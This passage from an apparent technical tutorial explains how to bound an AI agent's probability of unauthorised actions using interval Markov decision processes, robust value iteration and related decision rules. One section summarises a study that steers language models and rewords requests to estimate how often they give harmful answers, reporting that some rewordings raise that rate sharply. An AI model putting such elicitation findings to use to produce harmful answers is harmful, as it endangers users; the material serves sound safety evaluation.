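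The choice of prior matters most for rare failures. Suppose a move never occurred in 2,000 visits. A prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 0.15%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for an analyst with no information, gives 0.10%. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals unless the prior is known, because otherwise the choice of prior lacks justification. Nilim and El Ghaoui avoid them for much the same reason.

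Suilen and colleagues use a set of priors. Each transition starts with a range of guesses for its probability and a range for how many observations those guesses count as. In their experiments, the guesses ran from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and counted as 5 to 10 observations. On most of their test problems, this method was the first to find a good policy, and its performance estimates were conservative, with some exceptions.

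Such intervals have no confidence guarantee, and with plenty of data they become far too narrow for certification. With the same settings, the 200 moves from W to R in 2,000 visits would give an interval of 9.95% to 10.45%. If the true probability were 10%, an interval computed this way would contain it only about a quarter of the time. Schnitzer and colleagues allow these intervals when choosing a policy, but use confidence intervals computed from separate data when certifying it.

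### Moves that never occurred

If a move has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in 2,000 visits is (1−p)^2000. This falls to 5% at p = 0.0015, so even if no failure occurs in 2,000 visits, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.15% at one-sided 95% confidence. That rate would produce 1,500 failures in a million visits. For N visits without a failure, the upper end is approximately 3/N. If the move is one of six that share the 5% error rate, as above, its upper end after 2,000 visits is 0.27%.

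A state the agent never visited has no counts, so Schnitzer and colleagues give each possible move out of it an interval from almost zero to one.

These calculations also assume that the analyst knows which moves are possible. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The chance of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 otherwise, and no finite series of tails can show which is true. They note that a guarantee over unlimited time requires either a complete list of the possible moves or a minimum size for any nonzero probability. An analyst who assumes such a minimum can collect data until the lower ends of the intervals for the observed moves together leave less than that minimum for any other move.

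The same jump explains why many algorithms forbid intervals that start at zero. Suppose an agent in R keeps retrying and has between a 0% and 1% chance of moving to U at each attempt, with no other way out. It never fails if the chance is 0%, but it is certain to fail eventually if the chance is 0.0001%. Algorithms often begin by working out which states can reach which others, which requires a fixed list of possible moves. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao et al., 2022) therefore requires every interval to start above zero, except for an impossible move, whose interval is exactly zero. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo et al., 2024), however, permits lower bounds of zero.

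The usual remedy is to replace a lower end of zero with a tiny positive number. In the example this doesn't affect the upper bound for failure, because nature makes the moves to U as likely as possible. It can matter for a guarantee that the agent will eventually finish, because using a positive lower end means assuming that a way out exists.

### Random visit counts and repeated looks

The formulas treat N as fixed, but the number of visits to R, here 200, depends on the outcomes. An agent that returns from R to W may have another tool failure and visit R again.

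*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* handles this with an imaginary stack of cards for each state. Each card names a next state, drawn in advance from the true distribution, and each visit turns over the next card. The number of cards turned over is random, but the first 150 cards, for instance, are always an ordinary sample of 150. The analyst can therefore make the interval valid for every possible count by dividing the error rate among the counts. Allowing for any count up to 2,000 would increase the half-width at R from 0.117 to 0.181. Deciding beforehand to use only the first 150 visits gives a narrower interval, with a half-width of 0.135, but requires enough runs to make 150 visits almost certain.

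Stopping when the result looks good is more dangerous. A developer might check the bound after every batch of runs and stop as soon as it falls below the tolerated failure rate. Each interval may be valid for its own sample size, but the reported interval is valid only if the decision to stop did not depend on the data. With five equally spaced checks, ordinary 95% intervals miss the true value at least once about 14% of the time. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, with unlimited checks, Hoeffding and exact intervals are certain to miss some true values eventually. They found this mistake in most of the earlier work they surveyed on estimating MDPs from samples.

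A developer who plans to look at the data five times can give each look a fifth of the error rate, which widens the half-width at W from 0.037 to 0.042. Someone who wants to be able to stop at any time can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct simultaneously with the stated confidence. One version from Kueffner and colleagues tests every candidate value of p as the data arrive. Before each visit, a forecast based on the earlier visits assigns a probability to each possible outcome. After the visit, the test divides the forecast's probability for the actual outcome by the candidate's probability for it, then multiplies this ratio by those from earlier visits. If the candidate is the true value, the chance that this product ever exceeds 1/g is at most g. The interval contains every candidate whose product is at most 1/g.

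When 4 of 2,000 moves from W go to U, this method gives an upper end of 1.07% if the forecast starts with all values of p equally likely. The exact interval has a lower upper end, 0.64%, but it is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The confidence sequence also remains valid when visit counts are random. In the experiments by Kueffner and colleagues, the new methods needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

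### Sampling rare failures more efficiently

Even with the exact interval, bounding a failure rate near 0.1% takes thousands of visits. Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing from a process in which failures are more common and then correcting for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query.

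One way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers is to sample from an unsafe version of it. The unsafe version is made by steering, which means changing the model's internal activations to make a certain kind of answer more likely. Another model judges which of the sampled answers are harmful. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to the probability that the original model would give it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers drawn. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. In 1,000 draws from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is about 0.0001. Sampling from the original model would take about 10,000 draws to produce the answer once.

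If the unsafe version is too different from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models or switch to the original partway through an answer. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings.

The study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

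Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Across the study's tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate some probabilities around 0.0001. The comparison excludes every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the smallest estimates. The direct estimates are also imprecise. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

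The method needs access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models without extended reasoning. They suggest extending the method to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the probability ratios over the turns. An agent's run would need the same multiplication over many steps, and small differences between the models could compound into very uneven sample weights. Steering may also fail to produce some kinds of harmful behavior, and a modest number of samples would then give a low estimate with no sign that it was too low.

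When an agent is modeled as a set of states, it is simpler to start runs where failures are common. An evaluator who can make tools fail on purpose can collect 2,000 visits to R almost as easily as 200, without steering the model or weighting its answers. The chance of moving from R to U is the same however the run reached R, provided that R includes all the history that affects the next move and the artificial failures resemble real ones.

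### Runs that share prompts

Angell and colleagues also tested how rewording a request changes the probability of a harmful answer. Another model wrote 25 rewordings for each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but they could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would change the estimate less. When the researchers directly sampled answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, they confirmed that harmful answers were common.

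An evaluation that runs each prompt many times gives less information than the same number of independent runs, because runs that share a prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Their outcomes are independent only once the prompt is fixed. If the correlation between two such runs is r and each prompt has m runs, the variance of the observed failure rate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m−1)r. If the 1,840 runs in the example came from 92 prompts with 20 runs each, a correlation of 0.1 would give a factor of 2.9. If the same factor applied to the moves out of W, the 2,000 visits would give about as much information as 690 independent visits, and the half-width there would grow from 0.037 to about 0.063.

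An analyst who does not know the correlation can treat each prompt as a single observation. Hoeffding's inequality allows this because each prompt's failure rate is between 0 and 1. With 92 prompts drawn independently from the population of interest, the half-width for the average failure rate is 0.14 at 95% confidence. This half-width shrinks with more prompts but not with more runs per prompt.

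Schnitzer and colleagues keep the two sample sizes separate in the same way. They sample a set of environments, learn an interval MDP for each from recorded runs, and use the worst of the resulting performance bounds as the guarantee. They then bound the chance that performance in a new environment from the same source will fall below that guarantee. This risk was at most 2.7% with 300 environments and at most 5.5% with 150, both at 99% confidence. Extra runs within an environment improve the estimate of performance there but do not reduce the risk from unsampled environments.

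### How many visits a given width takes

The table gives the number of independent visits needed to bring the upper end of an interval within a chosen distance of the observed share. It uses an error rate of 0.05/6 per transition, as in the example, and assumes the number of visits is fixed in advance. The figures for an observed share of 10% are approximate. ProbGuard learned each household task from 30 runs. A state visited only 30 times would have a Hoeffding half-width of 30 percentage points.

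The counts are for visits to the state being estimated. The example agent visits R about once in nine runs, so it would take roughly 250,000 ordinary runs to collect the 27,404 visits to R that Hoeffding's formula requires for estimates to within one percentage point.

| Distance from observed share to upper end | Hoeffding, any share | Exact, observed share 10% | Exact, move never observed |
|---|---|---|---|
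| 5 points | 1,097 | 350 | 107 |
| 2 points | 6,851 | 1,800 | 272 |
| 1 point | 27,404 | 6,800 | 546 |
| 0.1 points | 2.74 million | 630,000 | 5,478 |
| 0.01 points | 274 million | 63 million | 54,804 |

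## Computing the worst case and choosing actions against it

The Hoeffding intervals for the example allow infinitely many combinations of transition probabilities, but finding the worst one doesn't require searching them all. One equation relates the worst case in each state to the worst cases in the states that can follow it, and a short procedure solves the equation row by row.

### The robust Bellman equation

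The two equations for x and y in the original example are Bellman equations. Each one expresses the value of a state as an average of the values of the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. The robust version lets nature choose the weights. Write F(s) for the highest chance that a run now in state s will end in U. Then

F(s) = max over p in P(s) of Σ p(s′) F(s′)

with F(U) = 1 and F(D) = 0. P(s) is the set of distributions that the intervals in the row for s permit. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. It gives the chance of failure if nature uses the distribution p now and makes the worst choices from then on.

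When the agent also has choices and the aim is reward, the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the equation as

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s. In the inner minimum, nature chooses the transition probabilities, from the set allowed for that state and action, that make the expected later reward lowest. In the outer maximum, the agent chooses the best action, taking into account how nature would respond to each one. Many papers also multiply the later reward by a discount factor slightly below one, so that distant rewards count for less. A finished agent's policy is fixed, so the outer maximum disappears.

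### Nature's sorting procedure

Solving the equation for one state means finding the most damaging distribution in its row. With intervals, this takes four steps:

1. Sort the possible next states from worst to best.
2. Give each one its lower bound.
3. Work out the spare probability, which is one minus the sum of the lower bounds.
4. Raise the worst next state to its upper bound, then the second worst, and so on until the spare probability runs out.

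The result is the worst distribution because moving probability from a better next state to a worse one always raises the chance of failure. Such a move is possible only if the worse state is below its upper bound and the better one is above its lower bound, and after step 4 no pair of states meets both conditions.

In the example, U is always the worst next state and D always the best, so the order is known in advance. The lower bounds in the row for W add up to 0.924, which leaves 0.076 to distribute. Adding 0.039 to U brings it to its upper bound. The remaining 0.037 goes to R, which brings it back to its estimate of 0.100, and D stays at its lower bound. In the row for R, there is 0.284 to distribute.

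| Move | Lower bound | Upper bound | Spare probability received | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W to U | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| W to R | 0.063 | 0.137 | 0.037 | 0.100 |
| W to D | 0.861 | 0.935 | 0 | 0.861 |
| R to U | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| R to W | 0.683 | 0.917 | 0.117 | 0.800 |
| R to D | 0.033 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.033 |

The equations for the failure probability become

x = 0.039 + 0.1y
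y = 0.167 + 0.8x

so 0.92x = 0.0557 and x is about 6.1%, eight times the estimate of 0.76%. From R, the worst-case chance of failure is about 21.6%.

About four of the 5.3 percentage points between the estimate and the bound come from the probability of moving from W to U. The exact intervals cap this entry at 0.64%. The worst case then has probabilities of 11.5% for W to R, 10.5% for R to U and 80.5% for R to W, and the bound falls to 2.0%.

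In a larger model, the order of the next states depends on their values, which are not yet known. Robust value iteration therefore starts with a value of zero for every state that is not a failure, runs the sorting procedure on each row, puts the results back into the equation and repeats. After n rounds, W is the highest chance of failing within n steps. In the example, it goes from 3.9% to 5.6%, 5.9% and 6.0%, then settles at 6.1%. Robust policy iteration instead solves the equations fully for one set of choices before improving them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports that policy iteration seems to be preferred because it solves nature's optimisation problem fewer times, but found no extensive experiment that confirms this.

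Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the best case. For the example agent, the best-case failure probability is zero with the Hoeffding intervals and about 0.2% with the exact ones.

A similar procedure works for an L1 bound on the whole distribution. Nature adds half the permitted distance to the probability of the worst next state and takes the same amount from the others, starting with the best. At W, it moves 0.037 from D to U, which gives the same choice as before.

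The intervals that start at zero cause no problem in this calculation, because the lower bounds for moves to D are positive in both rows. Every run therefore ends eventually, whichever probabilities in the intervals apply.

### Rectangular sets

The calculation treats each row separately. It uses the most damaging distributions at W and R without checking whether both could hold at once. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular. Intervals on separate entries always give a rectangular set, because each interval restricts a single row, as does the requirement that a row add up to one.

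The transition probabilities in different states may be more tightly linked than separate intervals can express. Suppose deployment will use one of two timeout settings for the agent's tools. With a short timeout, tools fail on 15% of visits to W, but the failures are mild and only 2% of visits to R lead to an unauthorised action. With a long timeout, tools fail on 5% of visits to W, but the failures are serious and 8% of visits to R lead to an unauthorised action. If the chances of going from W to U and from R to W stay as measured, the agent's failure probability is 0.57% with the short timeout and 0.63% with the long one. Suppose an analyst turns these figures into intervals, 5% to 15% for the step from W to R and 2% to 8% for the step from R to U. Nature can then combine frequent failures with serious ones, which neither setting can produce, and the bound rises to 1.59%.

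The bound is still valid, because the rectangular set contains both real possibilities, but it is more than twice as high as necessary. How much this matters depends on the source of the uncertainty. Sampling errors at W and R come from separate visits, so they need not offset each other, and it is natural to treat the rows as independent. Distribution shift usually has causes that affect several rows at once, such as a new tool or a different group of users, and a rectangular set ignores those connections.

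### Whether nature must keep its choice

A run can visit the same state several times. Under static uncertainty, nature must use the same transition probabilities at every visit, while under dynamic uncertainty it can change them. Static uncertainty seems to be the better model when an agent's environment stays the same throughout deployment.

For rectangular sets, the distinction often makes no difference. Iyengar proved this for reward when both the agent and nature choose according to the current state alone, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* cites a similar result for the probability of reaching a state in an interval Markov chain. The worst distribution depends only on the values of the next states. If there is no limit on the number of steps, those values are the same at every visit, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. The 6.1% bound therefore holds under either reading.

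A step limit can make the two readings differ. For example, one possible next state might lead to certain failure but only after three more steps, while another leads to failure at once half the time. The worst choice nature can make is the slow route when enough steps remain for that failure to happen, and the quick one near the end. If nature had to keep its original choice, the true worst-case probability of failure would be lower than the one value iteration gives.

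The distinction also matters when the set is not rectangular, as the two timeout settings show. If nature must choose one setting and keep it, the worst case is 0.63%. If nature can change the setting at every step, it can use the short timeout whenever the agent is in W and the long one whenever the agent is in R, which gives the same 1.59% as the rectangular set. Static and dynamic uncertainty can also give different values when the agent cannot observe the full state, even for rectangular sets.

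### Whether nature sees the agent's action

So far, rectangularity has concerned links between states. The actions in a single state can also be linked, and then the order of moves matters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with an agent that chooses between actions a and b, which both depend on an unknown probability x between 0.1 and 0.9. Action a leads to the poor outcome with probability x, and action b leads to the good outcome with the same probability. Suppose the poor outcome is worth 50 and the good outcome 100, which reproduces the survey's results.

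If nature sees the action before choosing x, it sets x to 0.9 against action a and to 0.1 against action b. With either action, the poor outcome then has a 90% chance and the agent expects 55. If nature chooses x without seeing the action, a high x hurts action a but helps action b. Nature's best choice is then 0.5, and the agent expects 75 from either action.

The agent can also guarantee an expected reward of 75 by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two actions, since the average of 100 − 50x and 50 + 50x is 75 for every x. This works only because the same x applies to both actions. If each action had its own interval, both could be at their worst at once, and the coin would not help.

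When someone certifies a fixed policy, the order of moves matters only if the set of allowed transition probabilities links different actions. Actions do not appear in a joint chain of agent and environment.

### How hard the problem is

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in the journal version of their paper, showed how the shape of the uncertainty set affects what kind of policy an agent needs and how hard it is to compute the worst case for a given policy. Their results, summarised below, apply when rewards are discounted and nature must keep its choice. A set is convex if every mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far.

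| Uncertainty set | Links it permits | Best policy | Difficulty of computing the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | None | Stationary, no randomising | Polynomial |
| Convex | Between actions in one state | Stationary, randomising | Polynomial |
| Convex | Between states | History-dependent, randomising | NP-hard |
| Not convex | None | Stationary, no randomising | NP-hard |
| Not convex | Between actions in one state | History-dependent, randomising | NP-hard |
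| Not convex | Between states | History-dependent, randomising | NP-hard |

"Polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No polynomial-time method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. History becomes useful when nature must keep its choice, because the agent can learn from past outcomes what that choice was.

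Interval MDPs belong in the top row, which explains much of their popularity. Replacing linked possibilities with separate intervals loosens the bound but keeps the calculation feasible. When there are only a few complete alternatives, such as the two timeout settings, the analyst can avoid the looser bound by solving one ordinary chain for each alternative and reporting the highest failure probability.

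### Software

In late 2024, PRISM and Storm, two established programs for analysing probabilistic models, supported basic calculations with interval MDPs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* judged PRISM slightly more advanced for intervals, particularly in helping users write their models. Storm had better support for parametric MDPs, in which several transition probabilities can depend on the same unknown quantity. A newer package, IntervalMDP.jl, performs interval calculations in the Julia programming language.

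General tool support was still limited. The survey lists L1 sets, discounted rewards and sets that link the actions in a state among the features tool developers should add, and it calls for a shared collection of test problems. These gaps matter little for certifying an agent with a handful of states. The whole calculation for the example fits in a spreadsheet, and a second person can check it by hand.

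### When the robust choice differs from the average choice

A developer who can still change the agent has to compare policies. Suppose the developer writes a new recovery routine for the example agent and tries it on 40 tool failures. The agent returns to work 32 times, finishes the task 7 times and takes an unauthorised action once. The observed rate of unauthorised actions is 2.5%, compared with 5% over 200 visits for the current routine.

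| Recovery routine | Visits to R | Failure estimate | Worst case, Hoeffding | Worst case, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 200 | 0.76% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| New | 40 | 0.49% | 7.3% | 2.9% |

Someone who trusts the estimates would switch to the new routine. Someone who compares worst cases would keep the current one. With only 40 visits, the Hoeffding interval for the step from R to U reaches 28.7%, and nature uses all of it. (Each interval has the same error rate as before. There are now nine intervals instead of six, so the confidence that all of them hold is 92.5%. Because they hold together, the bound is valid for whichever routine the developer picks.)

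The robust rule rejects the new routine only because it has less data. If the developer tested it on 200 tool failures and saw the same proportions, the routine's bound would fall to 5.8%, and both rules would favor it. When the rules disagree and sampling width dominates the intervals, it is often sensible to collect more data before choosing. Testing cannot settle the choice in the same way when most of the width comes from judgement about deployment, because whoever sets the widths then largely determines the result.

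Keeping the current routine also has a drawback, because if the estimates are correct, the agent fails on 0.76% of runs instead of 0.49%.

### An experiment with bus engines

*Robust Decision-Making Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) measures both the losses and the gains from robust policies in a classic economics problem. Each month, a maintenance manager decides whether to service a bus or replace its engine. Servicing costs more as the mileage rises, and nobody knows exactly how far each bus will travel. The data cover 37 buses and 4,292 monthly readings. The paper compares an "as-if" policy, which treats the estimated mileage probabilities as correct, with robust policies, which guard against every distribution within a confidence region. It sizes the regions as if each mileage level had 55 observations, the average in the data.

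The sets were small in absolute terms. In the data, a bus travelled more than 10,000 miles in a month 1.2% of the time. The worst-case probability was 1.7% with a 50% confidence region and 2.5% with a 95% region. Even so, the policies differed noticeably. At 75,000 miles, the as-if policy serviced the bus instead of replacing its engine 25% of the time, compared with 33% and 43% for the two robust policies. In one simulated history, the first replacement came after 20 months under the as-if policy and after 24 under the more robust one. Most people would not call it cautious to keep an old engine longer. A robust policy guards against a poor total on the measure the modeller chose, here cost, and it may take more of a risk that the measure leaves out.

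When the true mileage probabilities were the worst in the 95% region, the as-if policy did about 14% worse than its own model predicted. When the estimates were correct, it did better than either robust policy, as it must. Blesch and Eisenhauer then varied the true probabilities between these extremes, using the worst case of progressively larger regions. The 50% policy overtook the as-if policy once the true probabilities were as bad as the worst case of a 20% region, and the 95% policy did so only at the worst case of a 50% region. Protecting against large errors therefore worsened performance when the errors were small.

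In this experiment, Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the costs of maintenance and replacement above the published estimates. With the original costs, factors other than mileage determined most of the manager's decisions, and uncertainty about mileage had little effect. Before doing a more elaborate analysis, someone choosing between policies can check whether the same policy is best at both ends of every interval. If it is, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice.

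### Robust learning under changed conditions

Evidence from more complex systems comes mainly from simulated robots. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust learning methods and 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. They trained each method with five random seeds, froze the resulting policies and ran 20 episodes for each condition. They scaled the scores so that two fixed reference results for each task count as 0 and 100.

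The robust methods did better on average at all four levels of disturbance. Their lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and smallest, at 5.1 points, at the most severe, where someone worried about deployment would most want an advantage. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. In a separate test with several disturbances at once, the strongest robust methods scored less than half as much as they did without disturbances.

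A method's stated purpose also did not reliably predict where it would perform well. For example, a method designed for disturbed observations outperformed the others when the disturbance affected the robot's actions. One of the most successful methods against changed physics was domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many variants of the environment and optimises its average performance across them. Some of the benefit attributed to robust learning therefore does not come from optimising for the worst case. The results do not isolate the effect of the robust Bellman equation, which only some of these methods approximate.

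Two policies for opening a drawer both reached 99.6% on task performance under disturbance, but the one from a method that also controlled safety costs stayed within the robot's joint limits in 84% of episodes, while the one from domain randomisation never did. If unauthorised actions matter, the analyst has to include them in the quantity being bounded.

All of these methods act during training, which is often too late if the agent is already finished. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves the trained networks unchanged and changes how the agent picks its actions in use. The agent plans ahead with a learned model of its environment. At each imagined step, an adversary shifts the predicted state by up to a fixed distance, in the direction that most reduces the agent's expected reward. The agent then picks the action that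 does best in these pessimistic forecasts.

Herremans and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm and a one-legged hopping robot, with five trained policies for each. They varied physical properties such as friction, damping and torso mass. In every case they reported, performance declined less than the unmodified agent's. They then removed the adversary to test whether planning alone explained the gain. Most of the benefit disappeared for the hopping robot, but planning alone still helped the arm a good deal.

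The size of the uncertainty set mattered here too. Results for the hopping robot were stable for distances from 0.045 to 0.075 and worse at 0.12. Herremans and colleagues also had to stop each forecast when the learned models' predictions began to diverge. Without this safeguard, the robust planner did worse than the original agent on the arm task, because it planned for situations that its model predicted poorly. The method has no formal guarantee, since the adversary lowers the ordinary value of a state rather than its worst-case value. Adding such a planner also creates a new policy, which needs its own evaluation.

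None of these experiments involved a language-model agent. They suggest only that robust choices tend to help when conditions change within roughly the range the designer allowed for, and that an uncertainty set much larger than the real change can make performance worse.

### Answers to the charge of excessive caution

The Bayesian objection that a single extreme possibility decides the result is strongest when some possible conditions are bad for every policy. Suppose a developer compares policies A and B for two possible deployments. In the harsh one, A fails on 6.0% of runs and B on 6.1%. In the ordinary one, A fails on 0.9% and B on 0.2%. The worst-case rule picks A, although its failure rate is only 0.1 percentage points lower than B's in the harsh deployment and is 0.7 points higher in the ordinary one.

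Minimax regret avoids this. The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the best result available under the same conditions. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 0.7 points and B's is 0.1, so the rule picks B. Conditions in which every option does equally badly create no regret, so they do not influence the choice.

Blesch and Eisenhauer used the bus problem to find which size of uncertainty set works best under each decision rule. They drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each distribution in a grid of possible true mileage distributions, and computed policies for confidence levels from 0% to 100%. The policy with the best worst-case result used a 36% region, and the policy with the smallest maximum regret used a 10% region. The as-if policy did best on average when all the distributions had equal weight. Even the most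 pessimistic of these criteria led to a far smaller set than the 95% region analysts use by habit, so a confidence level suitable for certifying a policy may not be suitable for choosing one.

The two pessimistic rules agree when the best achievable result is the same under all conditions. In another example from Blesch and Eisenhauer, a player sees 50 draws from an urn, guesses the share of black balls and loses the square of the error. A perfect guess loses nothing, so the regret equals the loss. Both rules move the guess from the observed share toward one half, which helps when the true share is near the middle and hurts when it is near 0 or 1. By Blesch and Eisenhauer's formulas, the guess with the best worst case gives the observed share a weight of about 88%, while the guess with the lowest loss averaged over all possible shares gives it about 96%.

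A different remedy mixes pessimism with optimism. The Hurwicz rule scores each action as

(1 − α) × worst-case value + α × best-case value

where α lies between 0, which gives the robust rule, and 1, which considers only the best case. In the example, reversing the sorting procedure with exact intervals gives a best-case failure probability of about 0.2% for the current recovery routine and 0.03% for the new one. A developer would have to put about 85% of the weight on the best case before the new routine came out ahead. The rule thus shows how optimistic someone must be to justify a choice, but it cannot tell them how optimistic they ought to be.

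*Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) tested the Hurwicz rule on a simulated sailing boat with a damaged rudder. The boat had to cross a 40-by-40 grid in changing winds while avoiding reefs, and its planner could draw only 500 samples from the simulator before each decision. In 500 trials with random starting points and goals, moderate values of α earned up to about 10% more reward than a standard planner that ignores ambiguity. The fully robust setting could do much worse than the standard planner, and the fully optimistic setting also lost reward through unnecessary gambles. However, the boat spent more time on the reefs as α increased. For an AI agent, a higher average reward would not justify a similar increase in unauthorised actions.

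An analyst who has evidence about how likely different conditions are doesn't need to treat them all alike. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a drone whose risk of crashing depends on the weather. With historical weather records, the analyst can look for a guarantee that holds on 99% of days instead of one that holds even on the worst day imaginable. This requires records from the place where the drone will fly.

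None of these softer rules gives a bound on the failure probability. A Hurwicz score is lower than the worst-case failure probability whenever α is above zero and the best and worst cases differ, and a policy with small regret can still have a high failure rate. A developer may use these rules to choose a policy but still has to certify it by its worst case.

Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, use an interval MDP to find a set of policies that all reach a goal safely with at least a required probability, even in the worst case. While the system runs, a separate controller looks for the lowest-cost action the set allows, where cost might be energy use. If the search fails, the controller can take any action the set allows without losing the guarantee. In their experiments, this reduced costs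 and only slightly lowered the guaranteed probability.

The developer could use the same approach to choose between the two recovery routines. If the tolerated failure rate were 8%, both would qualify under the Hoeffding bound, and the developer could adopt the new one because it has the better estimate. At 7%, only the current routine would qualify.

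## Why bounds become loose on long tasks, and how to tighten them

The Hoeffding bound for the example agent is eight times its observed failure rate, even though an average run visits W and R only 1.2 times in total. Agents on longer tasks can take hundreds or thousands of steps, and errors in the transition probabilities can affect the result again at each step.

### How a small error grows

Take two models of the same agent, such as the fitted one and the true one. Suppose that, from every state, their distributions over next states are at most e apart in total variation distance. Start one run of each model in the same state. The two distributions share at least 1 − e of their probability, so one can draw the next states in a way that sends both runs to the same state with a probability of at least 1 − e. Repeating this keeps the runs together for T steps with a probability of at least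 (1 − e)^T. While they are together, whatever happens in one happens in the other. The probability of any event over T steps therefore differs between the models by at most

1 − (1 − e)^T

This is never more than Te, because the chance that the runs ever separate cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

| Steps | e = 0.001 | e = 0.0001 | e = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
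| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points per step can therefore change the failure probability by 63 percentage points over 1,000 steps. The driving simulator in the ProbGuard tests records ten states a second, so 1,000 steps cover 100 seconds of driving.

Some agents reach this limit, for example when one model gives an agent no chance of failing and the other gives it a 0.1% chance at every step. Most agents stay well below it, because an error matters only if it occurs in a state the agent visits and moves probability between next states with different risks. The example agent visits W 1.09 times per run on average and R 0.11 times. With Hoeffding intervals, nature moves 3.7 points of probability to U at each visit to W and 11.7 points at each visit to R. This adds 4.0 and 1.3 points to the estimate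 of 0.76%, which gives the bound of 6.1%. The same errors would raise the bound far more for an agent that visited W hundreds of times.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a similar result for rewards, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, with a discount factor γ. The most a policy can earn is then 1/(1 − γ). If the two models agree on the rewards, the lemma says that the value of any policy differs between them by at most

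γe / (1 − γ)²

The proof uses the Bellman equation. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two models' values at any state. In one step, at most e of the probability goes to different next states under the two models. The values of any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this shift changes the value by at most γe/(1 − γ). From the next state onward, the models' values again differ by at most Δ, which adds at most γΔ after discounting. Hence Δ ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the formula.

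Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this argument counts too much. It charges for another e of misplaced probability at every step, so over a long run it can charge for more probability than there is. They instead track how much probability the two models still share, which is at least (1 − e)^t after t steps. With equal rewards, their bound is

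γe / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ + γe) )

A discount factor γ of 0.999 is equivalent to a 0.1% chance of stopping after each step, so runs last about 1,000 steps on average. With e = 0.001, the original lemma allows an error of 99.9% of the maximum value, and the new bound allows 50%. With e = 0.01, the original gives 999%, which is meaningless, and the new bound gives 91%. The two bounds nearly agree when e is much smaller than 1 − γ, because the original is the linear approximation of the new one.

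No proof can improve on the new bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In one model, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a chance e at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward. They also note that a developer who optimises a policy in the learned model can lose up to twice the bound compared with the best policy, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one.

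### Longer runs also bring more data

Long tasks do not have to loosen the sampling part of a bound, because the extra steps can add data as fast as they add chances to fail. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps per run, always in the same state, and completes 300 runs without a failure. With 300,000 visits to that state, the 3/N rule gives an upper end of 0.001% for the chance of failure at each step. Over 1,000 steps this becomes 1%, the same as the 3/300 we get by counting whole runs.

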